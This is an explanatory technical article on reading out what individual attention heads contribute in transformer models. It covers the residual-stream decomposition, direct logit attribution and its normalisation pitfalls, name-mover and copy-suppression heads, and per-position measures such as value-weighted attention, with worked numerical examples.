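# Reading out what attention heads contribute in transformer models

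## What an attention head adds to the model's running sum

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items and scores the candidates for the next item. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are some models that translate, classify images or infer formulas from measurements. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the sequence to another, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Each head produces a vector (an ordered list of numbers), which the model adds to a running sum that it later uses to compute its output. Reading out a head's contribution means translating its vector into something a person can interpret, such as a list of the words the vector makes more likely.

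Reading out what attention heads contribute is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The field's usual description of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. They worked with toy models of at most two layers and say that most of their mathematical observations were not new, but the description caught on because it holds for models of any size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still starts from it.

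### From tokens to scores

A transformer works on tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens, and an embedding matrix that holds one vector for each. It begins by looking up the vector for each token of its input. The length of these vectors, $d$, is the width of the model. It was 512 in the first transformer, the translation model of *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and is far larger in big models today. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. The first transformer added a position vector to each embedding, but most current language models bring position in later, inside the attention heads (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

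Each layer after the embedding contains an attention block, with several heads that run in parallel, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update, and the model adds the update on. The vector that accumulates in this way at each token position is the residual stream. Write $x^{l}$ for the stream at one position after layer $l$, $a^{l,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in that layer, and $m^{l}$ for the output of the MLP. One layer's step, in the form that Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) use in *From Concepts to Components*, is then

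$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h} + m^{l}.$$

Repeat the step from the first layer to the last, layer $L$, and the stream turns out to be the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP has added at that position:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^{l}.$$

The terms depend on one another because each head computes its output from a stream that earlier components have changed. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons mainly erase what other components wrote by adding its negative. But once the model has run on a given input, every term is a fixed vector, and the terms add up exactly to the running sum.

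To produce an output, the model normalises the last stream vector and then applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. In layer normalisation, the common version, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. $W_U$ has one row per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. A softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all.

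Normalisation complicates the calculation because it divides by a number that depends on the whole stream. The usual solution is to run the model, record that number and treat it as a constant for that input. The map from stream to logits is then linear, apart from a constant shift, so each logit can be split into contributions from every head, every MLP and the embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this decomposition. Direct logit attribution, the simplest head readout, computes one head's contribution.

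Normalisation also happens inside the layers, but its placement varies. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream after every addition, which rescaled whatever earlier components had contributed, so the plain sum above does not describe their model. Modern models, according to Ferrando and colleagues, instead normalise before each block, so the block receives a normalised copy and the stream itself remains a sum.

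### Why a single head has a contribution of its own

The original description of the attention block makes it hard to see what each head contributes. Head $h$ first produces a result vector $r^{h}$ of length $d_{\text{head}}$, which was 64 in the eight-headed model of 2017. The model then concatenates the result vectors from all the heads and multiplies the combined vector by an output matrix $W_O$. This produces a single vector, and every head appears to contribute to every entry of it.

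Elhage's group cut the output matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head:

$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & \cdots & W_O^{H}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}.$$

Each column of $W_O$ multiplies a single entry of the concatenated vector, and each entry comes from a single head, so the equality is exact. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, states it in one line. The contribution of head $h$ is $W_O^{h} r^{h}$, a vector as wide as the residual stream, which we call the head output. If a nonlinear function followed the concatenation, no such split would exist, and we would need a convention to define each head's contribution. Software generally computes the concatenated form because one large multiplication runs faster, so an analyst who wants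 a single head output often has to recompute it from the head's result vector and the matching block of columns in $W_O$.

Some models add a bias, a fixed vector $b_O$, after the output matrix. The bias doesn't depend on what the heads do, and any way of dividing it among them would be arbitrary, so it is a separate term in the sum. The equations above omit it, as most of the literature does. Several recent language models, including Llama, have no biases in their attention matrices.

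### Where a head reads and what it writes

The result vector comes from two steps. For every position $j$ open to it, the head multiplies the stream there by a value matrix, which gives a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. It then averages the value vectors with a set of attention weights $A_{ij}$, where $i$ is the position it writes to. (Here $x_j$ stands for the stream as the head receives it, after any normalisation.) With the output matrix put in front, the head output at position $i$ is

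$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

So the head output is itself a sum, with one term per source position: attention weight times output matrix times value vector.

The attention weights come from a comparison between positions. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the position it writes to and a key $W_K x_j$ at each position it might read, and sets

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

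The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one over $j$. In a language model that generates text from left to right, $j$ runs only over positions up to and including $i$.

The four matrices always occur in pairs. Elhage and colleagues call the pair $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ the QK circuit; it determines which positions the head reads from. The pair $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given what it reads. (Many papers treat vectors as rows and write this map as $W_V W_O$.) The OV circuit is a $d \times d$ matrix, but everything it transmits passes through the $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers of a value vector, so a head in the 2017 model could write into at most 64 of the stream's 512 dimensions. The separate entries of a value vector have no fixed meaning, because rotating the coordinates in $W_V$ and undoing the rotation in $W_O$ would leave the head output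 unchanged. That is a good reason to decode the head output rather than the shorter vectors inside the head.

In Elhage's one-layer models, this separation leads to errors. A head can read the word "keep" from a few words back and raise the logit of "mind" when the current word is "in", and of "bay" when the current word is "at". But the OV circuit's output for "keep" depends only on "keep", so a single head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Errors of this type were common in the models' weights.

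The separation also makes heads easier to analyse than MLPs. With the attention weights fixed at their values for a given input, a head's output is a linear function of the stream it reads. No comparable step works for an MLP, because its nonlinear function sits between its two matrices.

All this still holds under two variations. Some models add a bias to the value vectors. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias contributes the same vector, $W_O$ times the bias, at every position, and unlike $b_O$ it belongs to a particular head. Other models, such as Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own head output because it keeps its own queries and its own block of the output matrix.

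### The same sum in numbers

A model small enough to work through by hand has a stream of width 3, a single layer, two heads with $d_{\text{head}} = 2$, and an output vocabulary of three tokens: `sin`, `+` and `x`. Its input has three positions, and the last one produces the prediction. At that position head A has attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on positions 1, 2 and 3, whose value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The weighted average is $r = (0.8,\ 1.4)$. Head A's block of the output matrix is

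$$W_O^{A} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{bmatrix},$$

so its head output is (0.8, 1.4, −0.6). Source by source, position 1 supplies (0.6, 0, 0.6), position 2 supplies (0, 1.2, −1.2) and position 3 supplies (0.2, 0.2, 0). With the other components filled in, the stream at the last position is:

| Component | Vector added |
|---|---|
| Embedding | (1.0, 0.0, 0.5) |
| Head A | (0.8, 1.4, −0.6) |
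| Head B | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.0) |
| Output bias | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| MLP | (0.6, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Final residual stream | (2.0, 2.8, 0.4) |

To simplify the arithmetic, this example's final normalisation only divides by the root mean square of the entries, as a simpler variant called RMSNorm does before its learned scaling. The root mean square here is 2, so the division gives (1.0, 1.4, 0.2). If the rows of the unembedding matrix are (1, 1, 0) for `sin`, (0, 1, 1) for `+` and (1, 0, −1) for `x`, the logits are 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. The softmax then gives probabilities of about 61% for `sin`, 27% for `+` and 12% for `x`.

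### Models with an encoder and a decoder

Most language models are a single stack of layers. The first transformer had two stacks, an encoder and a decoder, and so do the models that infer equations from data. The encoder processes the whole input at once, and its heads can read from every input position. The decoder generates the output one token at a time, and its self-attention heads read only from output tokens it has already produced. Each decoder layer also has a cross-attention block, whose queries come from the decoder's residual stream and whose keys and values come from the encoder's final output. The head-output formula still applies to cross-attention, except that $x_j$ is now an encoder vector and $j$ runs over input positions. The encoder and decoder have separate residual streams, and only the decoder's reaches the unembedding matrix, so cross-attention heads contribute directly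 to the logits, while encoder heads can affect them only through cross-attention.

ODEFormer (d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues, 2023) has this structure, with 4 encoder layers, 16 decoder layers, 16 heads and a width of 512. The encoder takes in measurements of a system over time, and the decoder writes a differential equation that would produce them. The decoder's vocabulary contains operators, variables and parts of numbers, so projecting a decoder head's output onto it gives fragments of a formula rather than the words a language model would give.

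### Readouts and interventions

An activation is any vector a model computes while running on an input. A readout decodes an activation without changing the computation. In an intervention, the analyst changes an activation and runs the rest of the model to see how the output is affected. Direct logit attribution, the logit lens and probes are all readouts. The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream partway through the model, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from an activation.

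Barez and colleagues call something a feature of a model only when there is evidence that its activation both predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between localizing and steering, but base it on the analyst's purpose. They therefore count causal attribution as localizing, even though it works by changing activations.

Su and colleagues both measured what heads write and tested whether it affects the model's answers. They studied Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model with 26 layers of 8 heads, and started from a direction in its activations that earlier work had associated with French. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and each head's output, and used the results to pick out five heads. When they multiplied those heads' outputs by −1 on 3,188 questions in French, the share of answers in French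 fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. The similarities alone could not have shown that these heads affect the language of the answers, because a head can write a vector that points towards French without any later component using it.

The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. When the same researchers reversed five heads that matched a "San Francisco" direction and asked the model for five cities in California, it omitted San Francisco but listed New York City, London and Chicago. They tentatively suggest that the direction covered more than the one concept in its label.

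## Projecting a head's output onto the output tokens

Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding matrix to a single head's output, which gives that head's direct contribution to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The method needs one run of the model and no training. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens interpretability library, starts with this method because the output is the easiest part of a model to understand. Unlike directions inside the model, each logit corresponds to a known token.

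### The procedure

Most analyses compare two candidates for the next token. In the best-known example the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the candidates are "Mary", which is right, and "John", which is wrong. For one head, the steps are:

1. Run the model and store the head output at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Store the final residual stream at that position too.
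2. Apply the final normalisation to the head output, using the scale of the full stream.
3. Take the dot product of the result with the unembedding row of each candidate.
4. Subtract one dot product from the other.

With layer normalisation, a head output $a$ contributes the following amount to the logit of token $t$ minus the logit of token $u$:

$$\Delta(a) = (w_t - w_u)\cdot\left(\gamma \odot \frac{a-\bar a}{\sigma}\right).$$

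Here $w_t$ and $w_u$ are the two unembedding rows, $\bar a$ is the mean of the head output's entries, $\gamma$ is the learned scale for each entry, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The standard deviation of the full final stream is $\sigma$. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, and it uses the root mean square of the full stream instead of $\sigma$.

Dividing by the standard deviation is the only nonlinear step in the normalisation, so the scale has to stay frozen at the full stream's value. Its learned shift doesn't come from any component and contributes to the logits once. Adding the shift to every head's score would count it 144 times in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

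The contributions of all the components, plus this shift and any other biases, should add up to the model's logit difference. If they don't, the calculation is missing something. The demo runs a similar check by projecting the whole final stream of GPT-2 Small on eight prompts, and gets 3.552, the same as the model's average logit difference. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in language models' mathematics, confirms for every case that the head contributions in a layer add up to that of the whole attention block.

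### Four components and two signs

Suppose a model is writing a formula and the next token is either "+" or "−". Its residual stream has width 2, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "+" and (0, 1) for "−", so the first entry of any vector counts towards "+" and the second towards "−". Heads A and B are in the same layer, followed by an MLP. The final normalisation divides by the root mean square, and every learned scale is 1.

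The final stream is (3.0, 2.7), and its root mean square is 2.854. The last column of the table shows the deliberate mistake of dividing each vector by its own root mean square.

| Component | Vector added | "−" minus "+" | Divided by 2.854 | Divided by its own scale (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.6, 0.8) | +0.2 | +0.070 | +0.28 |
| Head A | (0.5, 2.0) | +1.5 | +0.526 | +1.03 |
| Head B | (1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | −0.350 | −0.89 |
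| MLP | (0.4, −0.6) | −1.0 | −0.350 | −1.96 |
| Total | (3.0, 2.7) | −0.3 | −0.105 | −1.54 |

Head A makes the largest contribution, and it favours "−". Head B and the MLP together outweigh it, so the model gives "+" a probability of 53% and "−" 47%.

The wrong column nearly doubles head A's share, from 0.526 to 1.03. It also makes the MLP's contribution look almost twice as large as head A's, when it is really a third smaller. The column's total is about fifteen times the model's actual logit difference. Refitting the scale discards each vector's length, so a head that writes almost nothing can score as high as one that writes a long vector in the same direction. The mistake is easy to make in code because a model's normalisation function computes the scale from whatever vector it receives.

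### What the frozen scale leaves out

Freezing the scale makes the contributions add up, but a head's contribution then differs from the change in the logits that removing its vector from the final sum would cause. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare the two quantities in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They define a component's direct effect by subtracting its output from the final stream, normalising the remainder with the remainder's own scale, and comparing the logits before and after.

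Without head A, the stream in the example is (2.5, 0.7). Its root mean square is 1.836 and its logit difference is −0.980. The direct effect of head A is therefore −0.105 + 0.980 = 0.875, well above the 0.526 that attribution gives it. Head A made the stream longer, which shrank the contributions of all the other components, and those favoured "+" on balance. Attribution leaves this out. For RMSNorm with unit learned scales, the gap is

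$$\text{direct effect} - \text{attribution} = (w_t-w_u)\cdot(x^L-a)\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{s'}\right),$$

where $s$ is the scale with the head and $s'$ the scale without it. In the example this is −1.8 × (0.350 − 0.545), or about 0.35.

Baroni's team measured the gap for every head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens. It averaged 49.07% of the size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. They then removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement. The gap was zero in the resulting version of GPT-2 Small. A control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation had a gap of 57.85%, so the fine-tuning alone did not close it.

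The 49% error is for the logit of the correct token alone and does not carry over directly to logit differences. By the formula, the gap grows with the projection of the rest of the stream. That projection can be large for a single logit, but much of it may cancel in the difference between the logits of two similar tokens.

Direct effects also have a drawback, because they don't sum to the model's logit difference. The four direct effects in the example total +0.18, but the logit difference is −0.105. An analyst would use attribution to divide an output among components, and the direct effect to find what a particular vector changes in the final readout.

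Some components may act mainly by changing the layer normalisation scale. GPT-2 contains confidence neurons, which Baroni and colleagues found to be inactive in the models without layer normalisation. If a component only increases the norm of the residual stream, which pulls all the logits closer together, attribution with a frozen scale will give it a score near zero.

### Why compare two tokens

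Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head that raises all logits by 5 will seem to support "Mary" strongly and yet have no effect on the prediction. Subtracting two logits removes any such constant. The difference also has a direct meaning, because the log probability of a token is its logit minus a term that all tokens share:

$$\log p_t - \log p_u = \ell_t - \ell_u.$$

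Head B favours "+" over "−" because, before scaling, it adds 1.5 to the logit of "+" and only 0.5 to the logit of "−". Someone who looked only at the logit of "−" could mistake the 0.5 for support for "−".

The choice of the second token determines which part of the computation the analyst sees. On one of the demo's prompts, GPT-2 Small gave "Mary" a probability of 70.07%, "the" 4.67% and "John" 4.54%. Comparing "Mary" with "John" cancels much of the computation that leads the model to predict a name, which a comparison with "the" would include.

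Even with two names, the model may give one a higher logit for reasons unrelated to the sentence. In GPT-2 Small, the shift in the final normalisation raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the prompt. The demo therefore uses each sentence twice, once with each name as the right answer, so this difference cancels in the average.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) point out that the logit difference between a correct and a wrong name can rise just because the wrong name's logit falls, even if an unrelated third name becomes a stronger competitor. They add a stricter margin, which subtracts from the correct name's logit either the wrong name's logit or that of a name absent from the prompt, whichever is higher. In four partly trained language models, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages from other prompts. The logit difference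 rose reliably in all four, by 0.180 to 0.804. The stricter margin also rose in all four, but its 95% interval excluded zero in only two. They therefore claim only that the heads had worsened the model's preference between the two names.

### Why probabilities do not add

Readers understand probabilities more easily than logits, but the softmax function prevents us from assigning each head a fixed number of percentage points. If three heads each raise a token's logit by 2 relative to its only competitor, starting from even odds, the probability goes from 50% to 88%, then to 98% and 99.8%. Any of the heads alone would add 38 points, which makes 114 for all three, more than the whole probability. Crediting the heads in sequence gives them 38, 10 and 2 points for identical logit contributions.

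*TPA* (Lu, Lu et al., 2025) divides the probability of each generated token among its sources to detect answers that contradict the documents in the prompt. It decodes the residual stream before and after each block, and defines the block's contribution as the change in the token's probability. These changes add up exactly to the final probability because each block starts where the last one finished. Heads in the same block run in parallel, so the probability changes from decoding them separately do not add up to the block's change.

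Lu's group therefore returned to logits, computing each head's contribution to the token's logit and dividing the block's probability change in proportion to the exponentials of those contributions. They considered dividing it in proportion to the contributions themselves, but this becomes unstable when the contributions cancel. Because exponentials are always positive, every head gets a share with the same sign as the block's total. If the block raises the token's probability, even a head that lowers the token's logit gets positive credit. The shares work as input to a detector, but an analyst who wants to know which heads lower a token's logit should use the logit contributions.

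### Name movers and the heads that oppose them

Much of what researchers know about head contributions comes from studying sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) examined how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. The paper traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads.

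They started from the output and looked for heads that affect the logits without going through other heads. They intervened by replacing a head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, while blocking the change from reaching later heads. Later MLPs could still respond, so "direct" has a slightly wider meaning here than in direct logit attribution. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) supported the correct name most strongly.

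On average these three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, put 59% of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues projected the head outputs onto the unembedding rows of the names. The more attention a head put on a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, they applied each head's OV circuit to the residual stream at a name, as if the head read only from that position, and decoded the result. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

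Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the correct name, but they write against its direction and so lower its logit. When Wang's team reversed the sign of the OV circuit and repeated the copying test, the name appeared in the top five 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. The team called these heads negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

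Direct logit attribution finds most of the same heads with far less work. In the demo, heads 9.6 and 9.9 strongly increase the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 strongly decrease it. Head 10.7 alone makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the correct one. The attention blocks in layers 10 and 11 reduce the logit difference overall.

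McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained head 10.7 by studying it across the whole range of text the model was trained on. If earlier components already predict a token, and that token appears earlier in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. This hurts performance on the Mary and John task, because the token that earlier heads have promoted is usually right. Over ordinary text, it curbs naive copying and so improves the model's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match how often it is right. This fits the earlier guess about hedging. "Negative" therefore describes the head's effect on one task, and a score from a single task would be a poor guide to its general role.

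Later work on factual questions had the same difficulty. In a typical prompt, the statement that Australia's official language is Indonesian is followed by a question about Australia's official language. Here heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the true answer over the false one, and Ortu and colleagues had suggested that they do so by suppressing the false statement. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried prompts in which the first statement was true, and found that the heads suppressed the correct fact too. The heads had appeared to favour true answers because the first statement in the earlier prompts was always false.

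Dahiya and Blondin followed the same kinds of head through training in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts, because heads that copy the repeated name were already active. At that step, the head that most strongly lowers the repeated name's logit in the finished model gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention and contributed almost nothing directly to lowering its logit. Both increased as accuracy recovered. Putting the head's finished weights into early checkpoints of three Pythia models recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement in the logit difference over training. Suppression helps here because it acts on the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small suppresses the right one.

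Suppressing heads also exist in newer models and on other tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests five heads in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that appear to suppress the original answer when a question contains a negation. Replacing their outputs with those from the same question without the negation moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back towards the original answer, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%, a smaller contrast. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that heads in a model trained on Sudoku lower the logits of digits already present in a row, column or box.

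Direct logit attribution can miss important heads, since a head may act only by changing what later components do. Wang and colleagues found heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. *Detection Without Suppression* measured contributions by removing heads and found that such heads contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as name movers. In the Gemma model studied in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, some late heads have zero direct contribution, but removing them changes the result through later MLPs.

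### Architectures with a second normalisation

The procedure assumes that the head output reaches the stream unchanged. In some architectures it does not. Gemma 2, for example, normalises the combined output of the attention block before adding it to the stream. The vector that a head really adds is then

$$\tilde a = \gamma' \odot \frac{a}{s'},$$

where $s'$ is the root mean square of the whole block's output and $\gamma'$ is that normalisation's learned scale. The analyst has to freeze $s'$ as well, and apply both factors before the final normalisation.

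Heads A and B in the example together write (2.0, 2.5), whose root mean square is 2.264. If the model normalised the block's output, head A would add (0.22, 0.88) to the stream and its raw contribution would be 0.66 rather than 1.5. The embedding's contribution would stay at 0.2, so skipping the normalisation would overstate head A relative to the embedding. The learned scale can also change the balance between the two entries. With values of 2 and 0.5 for them, head A would add (0.44, 0.44) and favour neither sign.

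Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, used direct logit attribution on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Their prompts allow two kinds of ending, as in "The carpenter cuts the beam with a", which could continue with "saw", the instrument, or "notch", a feature of the beam. They describe the calculation without mentioning the normalisation after attention or the final normalisation. The normalisation after attention uses a different scale in every layer, which casts some doubt on their finding that the influential heads cluster in early layers.

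They did test the head with the strongest preference, which is in the first layer, by multiplying its value vectors by negative numbers. This cut the share of instrument endings from 75% to as little as 33% and raised the share of the other intended ending from 4% to 36%. The result is good evidence that the head matters, but it doesn't confirm the attribution, because 25 later layers could respond to the change.

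Other work leaves out the final scale. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) states the decomposition "ignoring layer normalization", and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their projections of name-mover outputs were not properly scaled, though they got similar correlations when they tried approximate corrections. For a single prompt and position, leaving out the scale multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking of heads is unaffected. In an average over prompts, however, those whose final residual stream has a larger norm get too much weight. Leaving out the learned scale $\gamma$ is riskier because $\gamma$ differs from entry to entry, so omitting it can change the ranking even within one prompt.

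### Token lists need a baseline

An analyst who doesn't have two candidate tokens to compare can project a head's output onto the whole vocabulary and read the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Any vector produces such a list, even a random one, and with tens of thousands of tokens to rank, it is easy to find a theme in the top ten.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) decodes the outputs of attention blocks in the middle layers and uses a language model to judge whether the lowest-scoring tokens relate to the concept that the prompt negates. For "Europe", these tokens included "Europeans" and "european". The judge found related tokens in more than 30% of examples, but the significance of that figure depends on how often the same judge would find related tokens in lists from other prompts or blocks. The lowest-scoring tokens may also be harder to interpret than the highest-scoring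 ones. When the paper decodes separate latent directions, the promoted tokens fit the concept, but most of the demoted tokens are uninterpretable.

One baseline is the average head. In the copying test of Wang and colleagues, a score above 95% is impressive mainly because an average head scores below 20%. A head can also be compared with itself, since it may promote a common token almost regardless of what it reads, which would put that token near the top of many lists. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, look for heads that find an answer in a long text when the answer requires some inference. They split each head's contribution to the answer's logit by source position and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the surrounding text, so a head that promotes the answer equally from every position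 scores zero.

Gema and colleagues then disabled the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The model's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. They also disabled the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which contribute to the answer's logit mainly from the surrounding text. These heads also made large contributions, but disabling them did no more damage than disabling random heads.

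## Tracing a head's contribution to the positions it read

Direct logit attribution gives each head a single number. A head's output is a sum with one term per source position, so an analyst can split that number into the contributions from each position. Analysts more often look for the source with an attention map, a grid of the weights $A_{ij}$ from every position $i$ to every position $j$. The QK circuit sets these weights, so the map shows where a head reads. What the head writes also depends on the OV circuit, which the map leaves out, so two heads with identical attention maps can push the same logit in opposite directions.

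### Weight, length and direction

Let $z_j = W_O v_j$ be the OV output of position $j$, which is the vector the head would write if it put all its weight there. The position's term in the head output is then $A_{ij} z_j$. The raw attention weight $A_{ij}$ ignores $z_j$ altogether. Value-weighted attention, $A_{ij}\lVert z_j\rVert$, is more informative because it measures the length of the whole term. The signed contribution to a logit difference also takes account of the term's direction:

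$$c_j = A_{ij}\,(w_t-w_u)\cdot\left(\gamma\odot\frac{z_j-\bar z_j}{\sigma}\right).$$

The other symbols mean the same as in direct logit attribution, and $\sigma$ is again frozen at its value for the full final stream. Every step is linear, so the contributions $c_j$ add up exactly to the head's total.

In the example of the model choosing between "+" and "−", head A wrote (0.5, 2.0) and head B wrote (1.5, 0.5). Suppose each head read from two positions. The last column gives contributions before the final scaling.

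| Head and position | Weight | OV output | Vector added | Value-weighted attention | "−" minus "+" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, position 1 | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.09, 0.18) | 0.20 | +0.09 |
| A, position 2 | 0.1 | (4.1, 18.2) | (0.41, 1.82) | 1.87 | +1.41 |
| B, position 1 | 0.5 | (2.0, 2.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| B, position 2 | 0.5 | (1.0, −1.0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | −1.00 |

Head A's attention map would suggest that position 1 matters more, because it has nine times the weight of position 2, but position 2 supplies 1.41 of the head's 1.50 contribution to the logit difference. Value-weighted attention correctly ranks position 2 higher for head A, but for head B it makes position 1 look twice as important as position 2. Position 1 raises both logits equally in head B, so all of that head's −1.00 contribution comes from position 2.

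The OV outputs in head A differ in length by a factor of more than 80. This is extreme, but large differences do occur. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that some input tokens get little attention but have very long value vectors. It points out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

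Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed value-weighted attention and tried it on BERT, an early language model whose heads can read in both directions. Earlier work had found that many BERT heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. They found that the vectors from this token were short, and shorter where the weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separator contributed little. They also trained German-to-English translation models and tried to match each English word to its German counterpart by picking the source word with the highest cross-attention score. For the English word the decoder had just received, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with value-weighted attention. The improvement is modest, since these are averages over five training runs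 with standard deviations of 3.7 and 1.5 points. For the word the decoder was about to produce, the best layers had error rates of 47.7% and 41.4%.

An analyst who has no particular token in mind can still use direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, project each term onto the attention block's own output $o$:

$$\hat c_j = \frac{o\cdot A_{ij}z_j}{\lVert o\rVert^2}.$$

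These weights can be negative, and they sum to one over all positions and heads. They show which positions determine the vector the block writes, but not how that vector affects any given logit. If head B were the only head in its block, position 1 would get 80% of the weight and position 2 20%, although only position 2 affects the choice between "+" and "−".

To compare the measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in mathematics problems by each one, set the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. In all four language models they tested, contribution weights best identified both the tokens that mattered and those that didn't, followed by value-weighted attention and then raw weights. They ranked tokens by the absolute size of the contribution, so the experiment doesn't test the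 contributions' signs.

The result also depends on protecting certain high-attention tokens, mainly the first one, from removal. When the researchers lifted this protection, zeroing the tokens with the highest attention immediately wrecked the models. The experiment's criterion is that removing important tokens should do the most damage, so this counts in favour of raw attention. The researchers argue that the protected tokens carry no meaning and would confound the test, so their ranking of the measures applies to tokens with content.

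Signed contributions are harder to turn into percentages because they can cancel. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. Zeng summed each instruction's contributions to the logit of the response's first token across all heads, then divided each sum by the total for both instructions. The two sums had opposite signs in 25.61% of conflicts between system and user, which Zeng interprets as the model detecting the conflict. Opposite effects on a single logit are fairly weak evidence of that. The shares can also mislead. If the instructions contribute −3 and +1, the total is −2 and the shares are 150% and −50%, so the instruction that lowers the token's logit appears to have won. Reporting the contributions instead of the shares avoids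 this problem.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of weight from almost every position but adds little to the head's output. Position 1 in head A is an example. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used language models. The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. Weight on a token with a short value vector has little effect on the output.

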